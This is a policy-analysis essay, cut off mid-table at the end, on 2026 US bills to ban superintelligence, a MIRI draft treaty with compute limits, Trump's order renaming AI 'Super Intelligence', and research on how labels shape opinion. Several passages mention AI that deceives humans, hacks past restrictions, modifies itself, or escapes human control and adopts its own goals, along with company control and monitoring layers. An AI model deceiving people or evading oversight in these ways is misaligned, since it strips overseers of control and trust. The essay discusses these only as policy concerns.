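The bill would pause work on "advanced" systems, which its section-by-section summary defines as those trained with 10^25 operations or more. According to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), the pause would start at once and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence is fully staffed and has set clear rules. After that, a company would need a charter to build or sell advanced AI. It would also have to submit its plans before development and get approval before public release.

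This is also the EU's threshold, so the pause would apply well beyond the two or three leading companies. An administration could also easily keep the pause from ending by leaving posts in the department empty.

A separate clause affects intermediate systems more than the pause does. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) quotes the bill as defining a "superintelligence precursor characteristic" as one that "could lead to" superintelligence. The bill lists six such characteristics and would ban anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system that displays any of them. The first is the capacity to "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development. Another is the ability to hack into computers by getting around restrictions. According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), others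 include the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive humans, or to modify its own functions.

None of these traits depends on training compute. The AI researcher (E) has the first trait by definition, so the bill would forbid it even if its developer had used a thousandth of 10^25 operations. D would probably fall under the same clause, because a million median AI researchers could greatly accelerate research. Its status would then not depend on what "human" means.

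Reason mainly objects that the clause already covers models on sale. In their press release, the sponsors said that today's models can hack into computers and "can automate research to build smarter AI". Reason concedes that people could dispute what counts as "greatly" accelerating research, but notes that "automate" has no such qualifier. A court might still read the clause as requiring a system that can automate the whole process, which would exclude today's models because people still set the priorities and often step in. But anyone facing up to 20 years in prison would want the bill to say so explicitly. Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI, and he praised medical breakthroughs, so he presumably doesn't want the broadest reading.

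"Precursor" is also an odd word for some of the traits. The biological design model (C) could help someone make a terrible weapon, but it would never become a superintelligence or help anyone build one. If prosecutors had to show that C's ability "could lead to" superintelligence, C's maker might escape the ban even though its list of traits seems to cover C. Weapons uplift is reason enough to restrict a model, and a separate clause would make that explicit.

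### After the November elections

*Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) noted that the bills had little chance in the Republican-controlled Congress. The sponsors wanted Democrats to make the ban a top priority if they won both chambers, according to *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* (Common Dreams). Democrats won both in November, and Representative Yassamin Ansari called for a pause, regulation and a permanent ban, according to Landes's *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*.

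Both bills were still in committee after the elections. They expire with the current Congress on 3 January 2027, so the sponsors would have to reintroduce them. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and President Trump, who has said he won't stifle AI's growth, could veto a bill that passed.

In a podcast interview released on 11 November, Casar proposed a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs and builds better AI, and thought some Republicans might support it. Such a bill would directly target E. It would also need to define "recursive self-improvement", a phrase that, according to Reason, appears only once in the larger bill, without explanation.

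### A treaty with a limit of 10^24 operations

An American ban would not bind other countries. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence, estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. They present their draft agreement as a practical version of the October 2025 prohibition. The United States and China would lead a coalition that would try to include every country.

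The agreement sorts new training runs by size:

- Below 10^22 operations, a developer needs no permission.
- From 10^22 to 10^24, the coalition must approve the run and monitor it.
- Above 10^24, the run is illegal.

The upper limit is a tenth of the figure in the Sanders and Casar bills and a hundredth of the figure in the state laws. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 operations to train, so training it again would be illegal. People could keep using existing models. This is the biggest practical difference from the American bill, which forbids possessing a system with a listed trait.

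A limit on hardware makes cheating harder. Outside a monitored facility, nobody may keep more computing power than that of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each chip does about 10^15 useful operations per second, roughly half its peak speed in low-precision arithmetic, 16 of them would take about two years to reach the illegal range (10^24 / (1.6 × 10^16) = 6.25 × 10^7 seconds). But they would pass 10^22 operations in about a week, so a small group could easily train a model that should have had approval.

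The coalition would also restrict research into better AI algorithms and research that could defeat its verification methods. Scher and colleagues say the restrictions should be as narrow as possible, and compare them with existing limits on nuclear and chemical weapons research. They want progress to halt before anyone builds an AGI that could automate AI research, so they intend to stop E, and also D if copies of it can automate that research. The table compares the three proposals.

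| System | October 2025 statement | Sanders and Casar bills | MIRI draft agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier model already in use | Permitted | Forbidden if it has a listed trait | Permitted, on monitored chips |
| New general model, 5 × 10^24 operations | Permitted | Not paused, but forbidden if it has a listed trait | Forbidden |
| Biological design model (C), 10^23 operations | Permitted | Probably forbidden | Needs approval and monitoring |
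| A million professionals (D) | Permitted | Forbidden, on most readings | Forbidden to train above 10^24 |
| AI researcher (E) | Permitted, except to build superintelligence | Forbidden | Forbidden to train above 10^24; its research restricted at any size |

The agreement is weakest against a version of D or E that someone finished training before the agreement took effect. Scher and colleagues wrote when the models in use were much weaker than GPT-6 Astra, so keeping "current" AI seemed fairly safe to them. If the coalition formed after D existed, the training limit would come too late, and the agreement would depend entirely on inspectors who could see what a million copies were doing.

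### Forbidding something nobody can test

All three proposals would ban a system that doesn't exist yet. Nobody can test a superintelligence before somebody builds one, and supporters of a ban think that by then it may be too late to act on the results. So a workable ban has to rely on a proxy, such as training compute or an early warning sign, which will also block some systems that would never have become superintelligent.

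Supporters reply that this margin is deliberate. Scher and colleagues say nobody knows how much training would produce dangerous abilities, and that setting the limit too high would do far more harm than setting it too low. They consider even a 10% chance of human extinction unacceptable, and point out that in fields such as nuclear power, governments take strict precautions against risks hundreds of times less likely. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI who supports the Sanders and Casar bill, accepts that superintelligence might go "extremely right", but says "we shouldn't be playing such games".

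The gap between a compute limit and the compute needed for superintelligence shrinks as training methods improve. The table shows how long each limit would prevent anyone from training a superintelligence, assuming for illustration that this would take 10^28 operations with today's methods.

| Limit on training | Efficiency triples each year | Efficiency grows 30% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10^27 operations | 2.1 years | 8.8 years |
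| 10^25 operations | 6.3 years | 26 years |
| 10^24 operations | 8.4 years | 35 years |

At the faster rate, lowering the limit tenfold gains only 2.1 years, while slowing research makes every margin about four times as long. Scher and colleagues think a halt may have to last decades, so the research restrictions in their plan probably matter more than the limit. The restrictions are also the most intrusive part of the plan, because inspectors can count chips much more easily than they can find out what researchers are working on.

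A developer usually learns only after training whether its model has one of the traits in the American bill. A company whose tests showed that its model could greatly accelerate AI research would possess an illegal system, which discourages honest testing. Reason objects that the bill's criminal penalties extend to reckless violations, but that standard at least makes it risky to avoid testing on purpose. The bill also expects the new department to supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, so it could give developers who promptly report a trait a fixed period to remove it without penalty.

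Reason also objects to banning systems for what they could do instead of for harm they have done. This objection isn't strong by itself, because governments already restrict explosives and smallpox samples for what they could do. It is stronger against the traits whose only danger is that they "could lead to" something else. Testers can measure whether a model helps people make pathogens, but they can only forecast whether a model that speeds up research by half will lead to superintelligence, and informed people disagree enormously about that.

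### Miotti's treaty and its critic

Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, argued for an international treaty in the online magazine Persuasion, which later published a rebuttal. According to his critic's summary, Miotti argues that large AI systems are fast approaching a sharp transition to runaway superintelligence, after which they might escape human control, adopt their own goals and possibly wipe out humanity, and that only a treaty could stop this everywhere.

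The rebuttal in Persuasion disputes each step. It argues that intelligence is a subjective judgement, more like beauty than weight, so it makes no sense to ask whether machines have exceeded ours. It also argues that programs that write better programs are nothing new, and that improvement nearly always levels off in the real world. In its view, AI seems likelier to save humanity than to destroy it. The same system that could design a deadly virus might design a universal vaccine, and a ban would stop both.

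The point about intelligence is a serious problem for the October 2025 statement and for half of the American definition, since a court would have to decide whether an AI "exceeds" people across most domains. It matters little for the MIRI draft, which counts operations instead of measuring intelligence. The point about levelling off is weaker, because improvement could level off far above human ability. The claim that AI will probably do more good than harm doesn't help much either, because Scher and colleagues could agree and still refuse to accept a 10% chance of extinction.

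The vaccine example is the strongest part of the rebuttal, though it doesn't apply equally to both proposals. The MIRI draft would allow a specialised biology model trained with 10^23 operations if the coalition approved it. The American bill might forbid the same model, because a program with enough knowledge of viruses to design vaccines could probably also help make a weapon. The MIRI draft would prevent more capable general models in the future, and nobody can say how many cures they would have led to.

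Miotti's critic still wants independent experts to monitor, test and approve at least the more powerful AI systems. Sanders and Casar plan something similar for the years after their pause, but he would let companies keep building while the experts get organised rather than make them wait.

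## The US government's use of "Super Intelligence" for all AI

On 23 September 2026, Sanders and Casar introduced their bills to ban superintelligence. Six days later, President Trump ordered the executive branch to use "Super Intelligence" for all AI, including products that nobody has proposed to ban.

### From a poll to an executive order

On 19 September, Trump asked his followers on Truth Social to choose a new name for AI from Superior Intelligence, Extreme Intelligence and Supreme Intelligence, according to IBTimes UK's *'The Path To Losing All 50 States'*. On 22 September, in a speech to the UN General Assembly, he announced the name "Super Intelligence", which had not been among the options. He argued that the word "artificial" makes the technology "sound fake", according to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*. Michael Kratsios, his science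 and technology adviser, used the new name in a speech to the UN Security Council the next day. In the same speech, he argued against new international bodies that could constrain innovation, according to Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As “Super Intelligence”*.

On 25 September, after Trump met China's president, Xi Jinping, the United States announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" between the two countries. The United States said both sides had agreed to the term. Beijing said it valued Washington's use of the term, but its own statement the next day called the talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation* (September 2026). The difference in names matters little while the two governments are only talking, but they would have to agree on a definition before signing anything about "super intelligence".

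Trump signed Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating the Era of Super Intelligence* (2026), on 29 September. He had previewed it that morning by saying the technology is "not artificial. It's very powerful."

On the same day, he and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Accord is voluntary. According to Arnold & Porter's *What’s In A Name?* (2026), an analysis by a law firm, it sets out four layers of control:

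- Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment. They cover cyber, biological and chemical threats, and should keep models from hacking into other systems.
- An internal team checks that the controls work.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks them too.
- An independent committee of the board oversees all of this and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

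Despite its title, the Accord calls on "every company that is training and deploying frontier models" to adopt these measures. It uses the existing term "frontier models" for a narrower class than all AI, since a company that sells spam filters, for example, has little need for a board committee to watch for biological weapons.

On 4 October, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Its members include Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). The name is also confusing because Clayton oversees the country's spy agencies, which use "intelligence" to mean secret information.

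Four days later, Trump posted that the White House considers people "THE ENEMY" if they use "Artificial Intelligence" instead of the new term. On 28 November he criticised Shannon Bream, a Fox News host, for using the old name instead of the new term. He added that Paul Atkins, the chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates financial markets, "will soon be making that term mandatory". He didn't say who would have to use it.

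### What the order requires

The order is much narrower than these posts. Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’* reproduces the order's four sections in full.

Section 1 of the order requires executive agencies to use "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" as far as the law permits, and states that the executive branch "will not acknowledge" the old terms "in any applicable setting". The order doesn't explain what that means in practice. An agency could hardly ignore a complaint about AI if the statute it enforces uses that term. Even so, Arnold & Porter advises companies to choose their words carefully in proposals, filings and replies to agencies, though they may want to keep the old term when they cite an existing law or contract.

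Section 2 requires agencies to make the change in official correspondence, public communications, websites, reports, policy documents and other non-statutory documents. They don't have to rewrite existing regulations, presidential actions, contracts, grants or historical documents.

Section 3 defines the new term by citing a definition of artificial intelligence in federal law, given in Counsel Stack's *15 U.S.C. § 9401*. Under that definition, AI is a machine-based system that can, for objectives set by people, make predictions, recommendations or decisions that influence real or virtual environments. The system uses input from machines and people to perceive its environment, builds a model from what it perceives, and uses the model to work out options.

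This definition sets no minimum level of ability. A program that predicts which emails are spam can meet it as easily as GPT-6 Astra does. The definition therefore fits poorly with Section 1, which justifies the new name by the abilities of "today's frontier systems".

The same section of the order allows for a later change. It gave the president's science adviser 60 days to propose a legal definition that reflects the abilities described in Section 1. The proposal had to cover three matters:

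- whether the new definition should modify, expand or replace the existing definition of AI
- which other statutes Congress would need to amend to match
- what else the president or agencies should do to apply it

The deadline was 28 November, the day of Trump's post about the SEC. IBTimes UK's *Brit Hume Slaps Down Trump's SI Mandate* noted the deadline but did not report that Kratsios had met it. There is no public sign that he delivered a proposal, and the order doesn't require anyone to publish one.

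The proposal matters more than the rest of the order because Congress could use it to change which systems a law covers. Suppose a law requires agencies to list the AI they use, and Congress replaces "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", defined to include only highly capable systems. Agencies could then leave a simple program that decides who gets a benefit off the list, even if it made serious errors. But if Congress kept the old term for all AI and added a narrower one for the most capable systems, the law would usefully distinguish those systems from other AI. Whether the narrower class matched intermediate systems would depend on its wording. For example, a test of broad ability would exclude the biological design model (C).

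Section 4 contains standard provisions, including one barring lawsuits to enforce the order. Arnold & Porter says the order changes no statute, places no obligations on private parties and has no penalties.

### One sentence with two meanings

Suppose a department receives this invented instruction: "Report on the risks of super intelligence in your field within a year." The table shows which systems the report should cover under the order's definition and under Bostrom's, which requires an intellect that greatly exceeds people in virtually all domains of interest.

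| System | The order's meaning | Bostrom's meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Spam filter | Included | Not included |
| GPT-6 Astra (A) | Included | Not included |
| Agents that attacked Hugging Face (B) | Included | Not included |
| Biological design model (C) | Included | Not included |
| A million professionals (D) | Included | Not included |
| AI researcher (E) | Included | Not included, though its successor might be |
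| AI far better than people at virtually everything | Included | Included |

Neither meaning separates the five test cases from the spam filter. If the department uses 200 AI systems, three of them frontier models and the rest routine programs, it would report on all of them under the order and none under Bostrom's definition. An official worried about catastrophes would want the report to concentrate on the three frontier models.

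The order's definition refers to objectives that people have set, so a lawyer could argue that a superintelligence that had rejected its instructions and chosen its own goals was no longer "Super Intelligence". The argument would probably fail, and the last row would still fit both meanings, because the definition requires only that a system *can* work towards human objectives.

Two people can also make opposite claims and both be right if one says "super intelligence is already helping doctors", using the order's definition, and the other says "nobody has built super intelligence", using Bostrom's. Capital letters and a space distinguish the two terms in writing, but not in speech, and writers don't use them consistently. A Federal Trade Commission press release used the single word "superintelligence", according to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports Trump's "Super Intelligence"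 Rebrand Meets Uneven Adoption* (2026). The distinction can also disappear in translation. The Russian headline of 72news.ru's *Трамп решил сделать термин «суперинтеллект» обязательным* (2026) uses one lower-case word for "superintelligence", so a Russian reader could think Trump had ordered companies to claim they had built it.

Context often makes the meaning clear. Bulusu (2026) reported in *SEC chair calls for industry collaboration on high-quality data standards* that Atkins said the rise of "super intelligence (SI)" could make markets more efficient and warned that the technology depends on good data. Few people in the audience would have thought he meant a machine that outperforms humans at everything. The risk of misunderstanding is greater in documents about safety, where both meanings make sense. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops tests and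 standards for AI, has published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training and Evaluation*. A reader who knows only the older meaning could reasonably conclude that somebody is training a superintelligence and that the government is preparing for accidents.

### How far agencies have changed their language

NIST announced that it was updating its communications to follow the order. On its list of publications, the document on incidents appears above older items that still use "Artificial Intelligence" and mention the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests advanced models. The new document comes from a centre whose name begins "Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards", so NIST seems to have removed "AI" from the centre's name too.

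Other agencies have gone further. *State Department orders 'super intelligence' wording across all official communications* (DiMolfetta and Heckman, 2026) describes an internal cable that applies the change to emails, speeches, websites and official titles, but not to legal language or historical records. The Pentagon renamed its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office. According to 72news.ru's summary of an article in The Atlantic, the departments of Energy, Labor and Homeland Security rewrote their websites, although traces of the old name remain. On 16 November, the Food and Drug Administration began using "super intelligence" in public communications and said that companies submitting information to it had no new obligations. A Commerce Department notice on 27 November used the term for an export programme.

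Adoption was uneven at first. The Pentagon announced an "AI" initiative a day after the order. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said "AI" in an interview on 3 October, and Trump has sometimes said it too. Newsroom America's summary of the MIT Technology Review article says that recent press releases from the Department of Health and Human Services did not use the new term. The National Institutes of Health, which belongs to that department, put up banners to warn visitors that they might see both terms.

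The term also appears in government purchasing. Immigration and Customs Enforcement asked companies to build "SI-powered" surveillance for detention centres. Firms that want the contract now have a reason to describe their products that way, even though the order doesn't bind them.

### Whether the SEC can make companies use the term

By the end of November, the SEC had used the term but had not announced any rule requiring companies to use it. It held a roundtable on 9 November about machine-understandable data "in the age of super intelligence", according to Newsroom America's *SEC Chairman Atkins Delivers Closing Remarks at Roundtable on Machine-Understandable Data* (2026). Yeni Şafak's *Trump says US market regulator to require 'super intelligence' term* noted that Trump gave no timeline and that the commission had not commented.

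The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of ‘super intelligence’ term* (2026) describes several options for the SEC. The agency could define "super intelligence" and then treat similar words as misleading to investors. Its staff could issue guidance, look for the old term in companies' filings and ask why they used it. A binding requirement would probably need a formal rule, and the SEC would have to weigh that rule's costs to companies against its benefits.

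Any of these could lead to a lawsuit, because the First Amendment limits the government's power to compel speech. In 2015, an appeals court ruled that the SEC could not force companies to use particular wording, according to 72news.ru. William Birdthistle, who used to run the SEC's investment management division, doubts that the agency could make companies comply even if it used every tool it has. Informal pressure may work better than a rule, since a company that needs the SEC's approval for a share offering may not want to argue with the agency over wording.

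Requiring companies to use the term would also conflict with the purpose of disclosure rules, which is to give investors accurate information. If a parking software company had to tell investors that it sells "Super Intelligence", some might pay too much for its shares. The SEC could reduce this risk by making companies print the definition beside the term, but "artificial intelligence" already conveys that meaning without one.

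### How companies and the press have responded

Elon Musk has adopted the name most enthusiastically. He corrected himself from "AI" to "SI" at a White House event, and SpaceXAI has become SpaceXSI. He has more reason than most to please the administration, because its America.gov portal uses his company's Grok model. Marc Benioff, the chief executive of Salesforce, has also supported the change. The other companies signed the Accord, but this is weak evidence that they have adopted the word, since the White House chose the document's name.

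Outside government, most people seem to have kept saying "AI". Hindustan Times' *‘Accuracy in language’* judged in late November that "Super Intelligence" had not gained acceptance. Trump complained that Fox News and The Wall Street Journal "go out of their way" to avoid the new name. Bream still said "AI" on her programme the day after his post, and told viewers that "the questions are still the same" whatever people call the technology.

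Several conservatives objected too. Brit Hume, Fox News's chief political analyst, wrote that no government agency can mandate a name for the technology, and the radio host Erick Erickson asked Trump to stop "with the newspeak". Both were responding mostly to the claim about the SEC. The order itself doesn't restrict which name broadcasters and the public use.

### The case for the new name

The administration's main argument is that the old name is inaccurate. According to a White House fact sheet, "artificial intelligence" implies that the technology merely imitates or automates human intelligence, while the new name conveys its true capabilities. This argument has some merit, because people use "artificial" to mean fake, as in "artificial flowers". Someone who thinks AI is fake may not take its dangers seriously, so a name that suggests great power is arguably a better warning.

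"Artificial" also means made by people, which is true of every AI system. John McCarthy and his co-authors used "artificial intelligence" in a 1955 research proposal, when machines could do little that anyone would call intelligent, and the term has since covered both weak and strong systems. "Super" is accurate for some abilities of some systems but plainly wrong for a spam filter. The administration's argument would support a new name for frontier systems, but the order applies the new name to all AI.

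The order also has a political motive. The Straits Times describes it as part of an attempt to improve AI's poor public image. A Quinnipiac University poll found that 71% of people preferred stricter guardrails on AI, and 73% would oppose a new data centre in their community. A government may reasonably try to persuade people that a technology is useful, but a flattering name can serve that aim while being less accurate.

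### What critics expect it to do

Many objections start from the fact that the term already had a meaning. Croxton's *'Super Intelligence'* (2026) called it an existing term of art a week before the order, and Tech Times UK's *Trump's 'Super Intelligence' Rebrand Creates A Bigger AI Problem* (2026) made the same point. Trump's other renamings didn't have this problem. When he ordered agencies to call the Gulf of Mexico the Gulf of America, no other gulf had that name, so officials still knew which water was meant. "Super Intelligence" is already the name of what many researchers most want people to distinguish from present AI.

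Federal documents' use of "Super Intelligence" for all AI is well documented, but the harm from it is mostly a prediction. Nobody has yet identified a safety decision that went wrong because an official confused the two meanings, and specialists can avoid the problem by writing "superintelligence in Bostrom's sense". Legislators and the public are more likely to be confused. A senator who supports a ban on superintelligence must now explain that the ban would not cover all the AI that a government website calls "Super Intelligence".

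The name could also make a dangerous goal seem normal. The White House used the term to describe America.gov, which answers questions about government services and is due to handle passport renewals. If people get used to a "Super Intelligence" that renews passports, a company's plan to build superintelligence may sound as harmless as a plan to improve a website. Alternatively, the name could sound threatening and make people more wary of ordinary products.

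Critics can also argue that the name is a substitute for regulation, and the timing partly supports them. Trump changed the name while arguing that tighter restrictions could hold back AI, and the Accord he signed that day has no legal force. But the administration already preferred voluntary measures before the order, so it probably would not have written strict rules under the old name either. The Accord may also acquire some legal force over time, whatever the government calls AI. Arnold & Porter points out that regulators could treat a broken public commitment as a deceptive practice, customers could write the commitments into contracts, and courts might use them as a standard of reasonable care. The signatories also accepted that it may make sense to turn the steps into law.

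Mondaq raises the more practical problem that federal terms may diverge from those in state laws, international standards and companies' compliance programmes. California, New York and Illinois still regulate "artificial intelligence", so a developer may have to use both terms for the same model. This is mainly a nuisance for now, because the two terms are defined to mean the same thing. It would become a legal difficulty if Congress gave "Super Intelligence" a different scope.

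The worry with the best evidence so far is that the term could become a test of loyalty to Trump, as both The Atlantic and MIT Technology Review have suggested. Trump has called people who don't use it the enemy, Secretary of State Marco Rubio urged a journalist to adopt it, and a lawyer nominated to the SEC used it at his Senate confirmation hearing. These events don't show that anyone has lost a job or a contract over the word. But an official who needs to warn the White House about a particular model must now decide whether to use the approved vocabulary, which has no separate word for superintelligence.

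## Evidence on how labels change opinion and policy

Critics of the name "Super Intelligence" expect it to confuse people, while supporters expect it to improve people's view of AI. Both groups assume that a technology's name affects what people think or do about it. LawAI claims more broadly that terms can strongly affect policy agendas and how well laws work. A label could do this by changing attitudes, by determining which systems a law or contract covers, or by letting people appear to agree while meaning different things. The evidence is much better for some of these effects than for others.

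### Ten names for similar software

The most direct evidence on attitudes concerns ordinary software. *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!* (Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues, 2021) reports two online experiments, mostly with British participants. In the first, each of 397 people saw one of ten terms and rated statements about it, such as "has intentions" and "is controllable by humans", from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The table gives the average ratings for five of the terms.

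| Term | Complex | Controllable | Human-like | Competent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial intelligence | 3.76 | 3.52 | 2.39 | 4.01 |
| Algorithm | 3.66 | 3.69 | 1.97 | 3.74 |
| Computer program | 3.51 | 3.91 | 1.76 | 4.10 |
| Robot | 3.82 | 3.93 | 1.90 | 3.85 |
| Sophisticated statistical model | 3.68 | 3.43 | 1.93 | 3.44 |

In one experiment, people rated "artificial intelligence" as more human-like and less controllable than a "computer program", but no more competent. The choice of term explained 14% of the variation in ratings of control and human-likeness, and 18% for competence. Some of the terms refer to different things, such as a robot and a statistical model, so the experiment partly measured what people think the words mean, as well as how a name changes their view of one system.

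Langer and colleagues also asked participants how well the system would do 13 tasks compared with a person, such as predicting the weather or diagnosing mental illness. The term used for the system made no significant difference to their answers. The researchers suggest that a direct comparison with people may lead participants to treat every term as meaning "not a human". The experiment could also have missed differences of about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale.

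In the second experiment, 622 people read a short story about a worker called Chris. In the story, a manager or a system with one of six names either assigned him maintenance work or evaluated his customer calls. Participants rated their trust in the decision from 1 to 7.

| Who decides | Trust in evaluating Chris | Trust in assigning his work |
|---|---|---|
| Manager | 4.61 | 5.38 |
| Artificial intelligence | 2.48 | 4.94 |
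| Algorithm | 3.06 | 4.73 |
| Computer program | 2.66 | 5.28 |
| Sophisticated statistical model | 3.67 | 4.60 |

People trusted a "sophisticated statistical model" 1.19 points more than "artificial intelligence" to evaluate a worker named Chris, a large effect of about one standard deviation. They trusted it 0.34 points less to assign his work. The task mattered more than the name, since people trusted AI 2.46 points more to assign work than to evaluate it.

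These participants knew almost nothing about the system except its name and its job. A legislator who has read a page about what a model can do would probably depend less on the name. The groups also had only about 45 people each, which gives a good chance of detecting a difference of 0.6 standard deviations but is often too few to detect smaller ones. So there is fairly good evidence that everyday names can change first impressions, but not that any particular name makes people more or less favourable in general.

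### What polls ask about stronger AI

No published experiment appears to test a label for intermediate systems. There also seems to be none in which all participants get the same description of a system but are randomly assigned the label "AGI", "superintelligence", "advanced AI" or "Super Intelligence" for it. Existing polls cover different kinds of AI, so differences in their results may reflect the systems people imagine rather than the words used.

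The closest label to an intermediate category is "Expert-level AI", which the Future of Life Institute (2025) included in a poll of Americans alongside "Superhuman AI". According to its summary, 49% expected expert-level AI within two years, and the same share expected superhuman AI within five. Few thought the first would quickly lead to the second. Nearly three-quarters supported slow and heavily regulated development, but that question was about "advanced AI", which could mean either, so the result doesn't show whether people want rules to start at expert level.

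*AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* reports that the median American adult expected AGI in two years but both human-level AI and superintelligence in five. Many researchers use "AGI" and "human-level AI" almost interchangeably, so the public may take a forecast of AGI to mean a less advanced system than its author intended.

Other surveys don't separate the terms. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked whether "AI presents an opportunity or a risk to human society", on a scale from 1 (always an opportunity) to 7 (always a risk). It also asked how far people agreed that "AI requires regulation". One respondent could have been thinking of a chatbot and another of an autonomous weapon. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (2025) analyses a 2023 survey of 1,099 Americans that used "robots/AIs", "LLMs", "chatbots" and other terms in different places. Langer's results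 suggest that mixing terms in this way could affect the answers.

Researchers could test names for intermediate systems by adapting the experiment in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026). Its participants answer questions about AI, read one of five randomly assigned sets of texts, and answer again. Four of the sets describe language models or recommendation systems, with or without human-like language, and the fifth warns of severe risks to society. In the adapted version, every participant could read the same description of a dangerous model under one of four labels. About 400 people per label would give a good chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations. The researchers should also ask participants which of several systems the label covers, to check that it doesn't make people worry about the wrong ones.

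### A federal survey that changed its wording

The US government has nearly run such an experiment by accident. The Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey now asks companies about "Super Intelligence", which it notes was "formerly referred to as Artificial Intelligence or AI". IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* compares the answers from 19 October to 1 November with those from the previous survey.

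| Does the business use it? | Previous survey | 19 October to 1 November |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 24.6% | 24.2% |
| No | 65.8% | 61.9% |
| Do not know | 9.6% | 13.9% |

The obvious explanation, which may be right, is that some companies that knew they didn't use AI were unsure about "Super Intelligence". However, the published files don't show when the new wording began. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, also explains that the survey goes to about 200,000 businesses at a time and that each business answers only once every twelve weeks. Consecutive surveys therefore cover different companies. The bureau could test the explanation much better by comparing each company's replies with those it gave twelve weeks earlier. Giving half of a future group the old wording would be better still.

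Even a small effect would matter to anyone tracking adoption. The share of companies answering "yes" fell slightly, but the share among those that gave a definite answer rose from 27.2% to 28.1%, so an analyst could report either a fall or a rise.

There is better evidence on whether people have adopted the name. IBTimes UK reports that Republican politicians have used it in about one in 12 of their online posts about AI since the order. During hours of Federal Reserve panels, speakers said "AI" 141 times and the new terms 25 times. The Daily Beast's *CNN Data Guru Exposes Brutal Reality After Trump Tantrum* reports that people in all 50 states searched Google for "artificial intelligence" more often than "super intelligence" over the past month.

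Harry Enten, CNN's chief data analyst, thinks the name could make things worse for Trump, because 88% of Americans said in a September poll that they worried about AI becoming smarter than humans. His guess is reasonable, but the poll didn't test how people react to the name.

Trump's own online vote on the name is not useful evidence, since his followers chose whether to take part. NOWnews' *川普高調替AI改名「超級智慧」！民調僅25%挺他 法律效力也成謎* lists "Super Intelligence" among the options, but other outlets say it was absent. Raw Story's *Trump scrambles to fix 'supreme' poll as MAGA melts down* (2026) reports that Trump revised the vote a day after posting it because one option had angered religious supporters, which may explain the difference.

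### Whether talk of extinction hides present harms

A related dispute concerns broader narratives about AI. Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype* argues that the real dangers are wrongful arrests, surveillance, defamation and deepfake pornography, and that regulation should rest on research into them. Such critics often add that warnings about extinction draw attention away from these harms. If they are right, a label that stresses catastrophe might also draw attention away from them.

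Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three experiments with 10,800 people in total, most of them American. Each participant read five headlines about existential risks, five about immediate harms, five about benefits, or, in the control group, none. They then rated whether AI could cause various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how much they would matter.

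The headlines about existential risk made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. The next table shows their effect on ratings of immediate harms.

| Rating of immediate harms | Scale | Earlier study | Third study |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | +0.12 |
| Their impact if they occur | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | +0.11 |
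| Their likelihood | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | +0.07 |

Only the first figure, +0.18, remained statistically significant after a correction for testing many hypotheses. The fall of 0.42, which would be expected if the headlines distracted people, narrowly missed significance after the correction. But the larger third study didn't reproduce it. That study's figures imply a margin of error of roughly 0.3 points, so a fall of up to about 0.2 is still possible, but one of 0.4 is unlikely.

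This is good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make individuals much less worried about present harms. It is weaker evidence about institutions, because legislatures have limited time and funders have limited budgets, while a person can worry about two dangers at once. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes this distinction and leaves open the effects on agendas, funding and regulatory attention.

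*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) also disputes parts of the institutional argument. Critics say talk of existential risk increased hype and investment, which then distracted people. A simpler explanation is that ChatGPT increased both the investment and the worry. To settle this, researchers would have to trace particular decisions, for example by checking whether a committee dropped a hearing on discrimination to hold one on extinction.

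### Advice on six terms

People who brief policymakers have had to choose words without waiting for such research. The 2023 Effective Altruism Forum post *What term to use for AI in different policy contexts?* compares six terms for non-technical audiences.

| Term | Reason to use it | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
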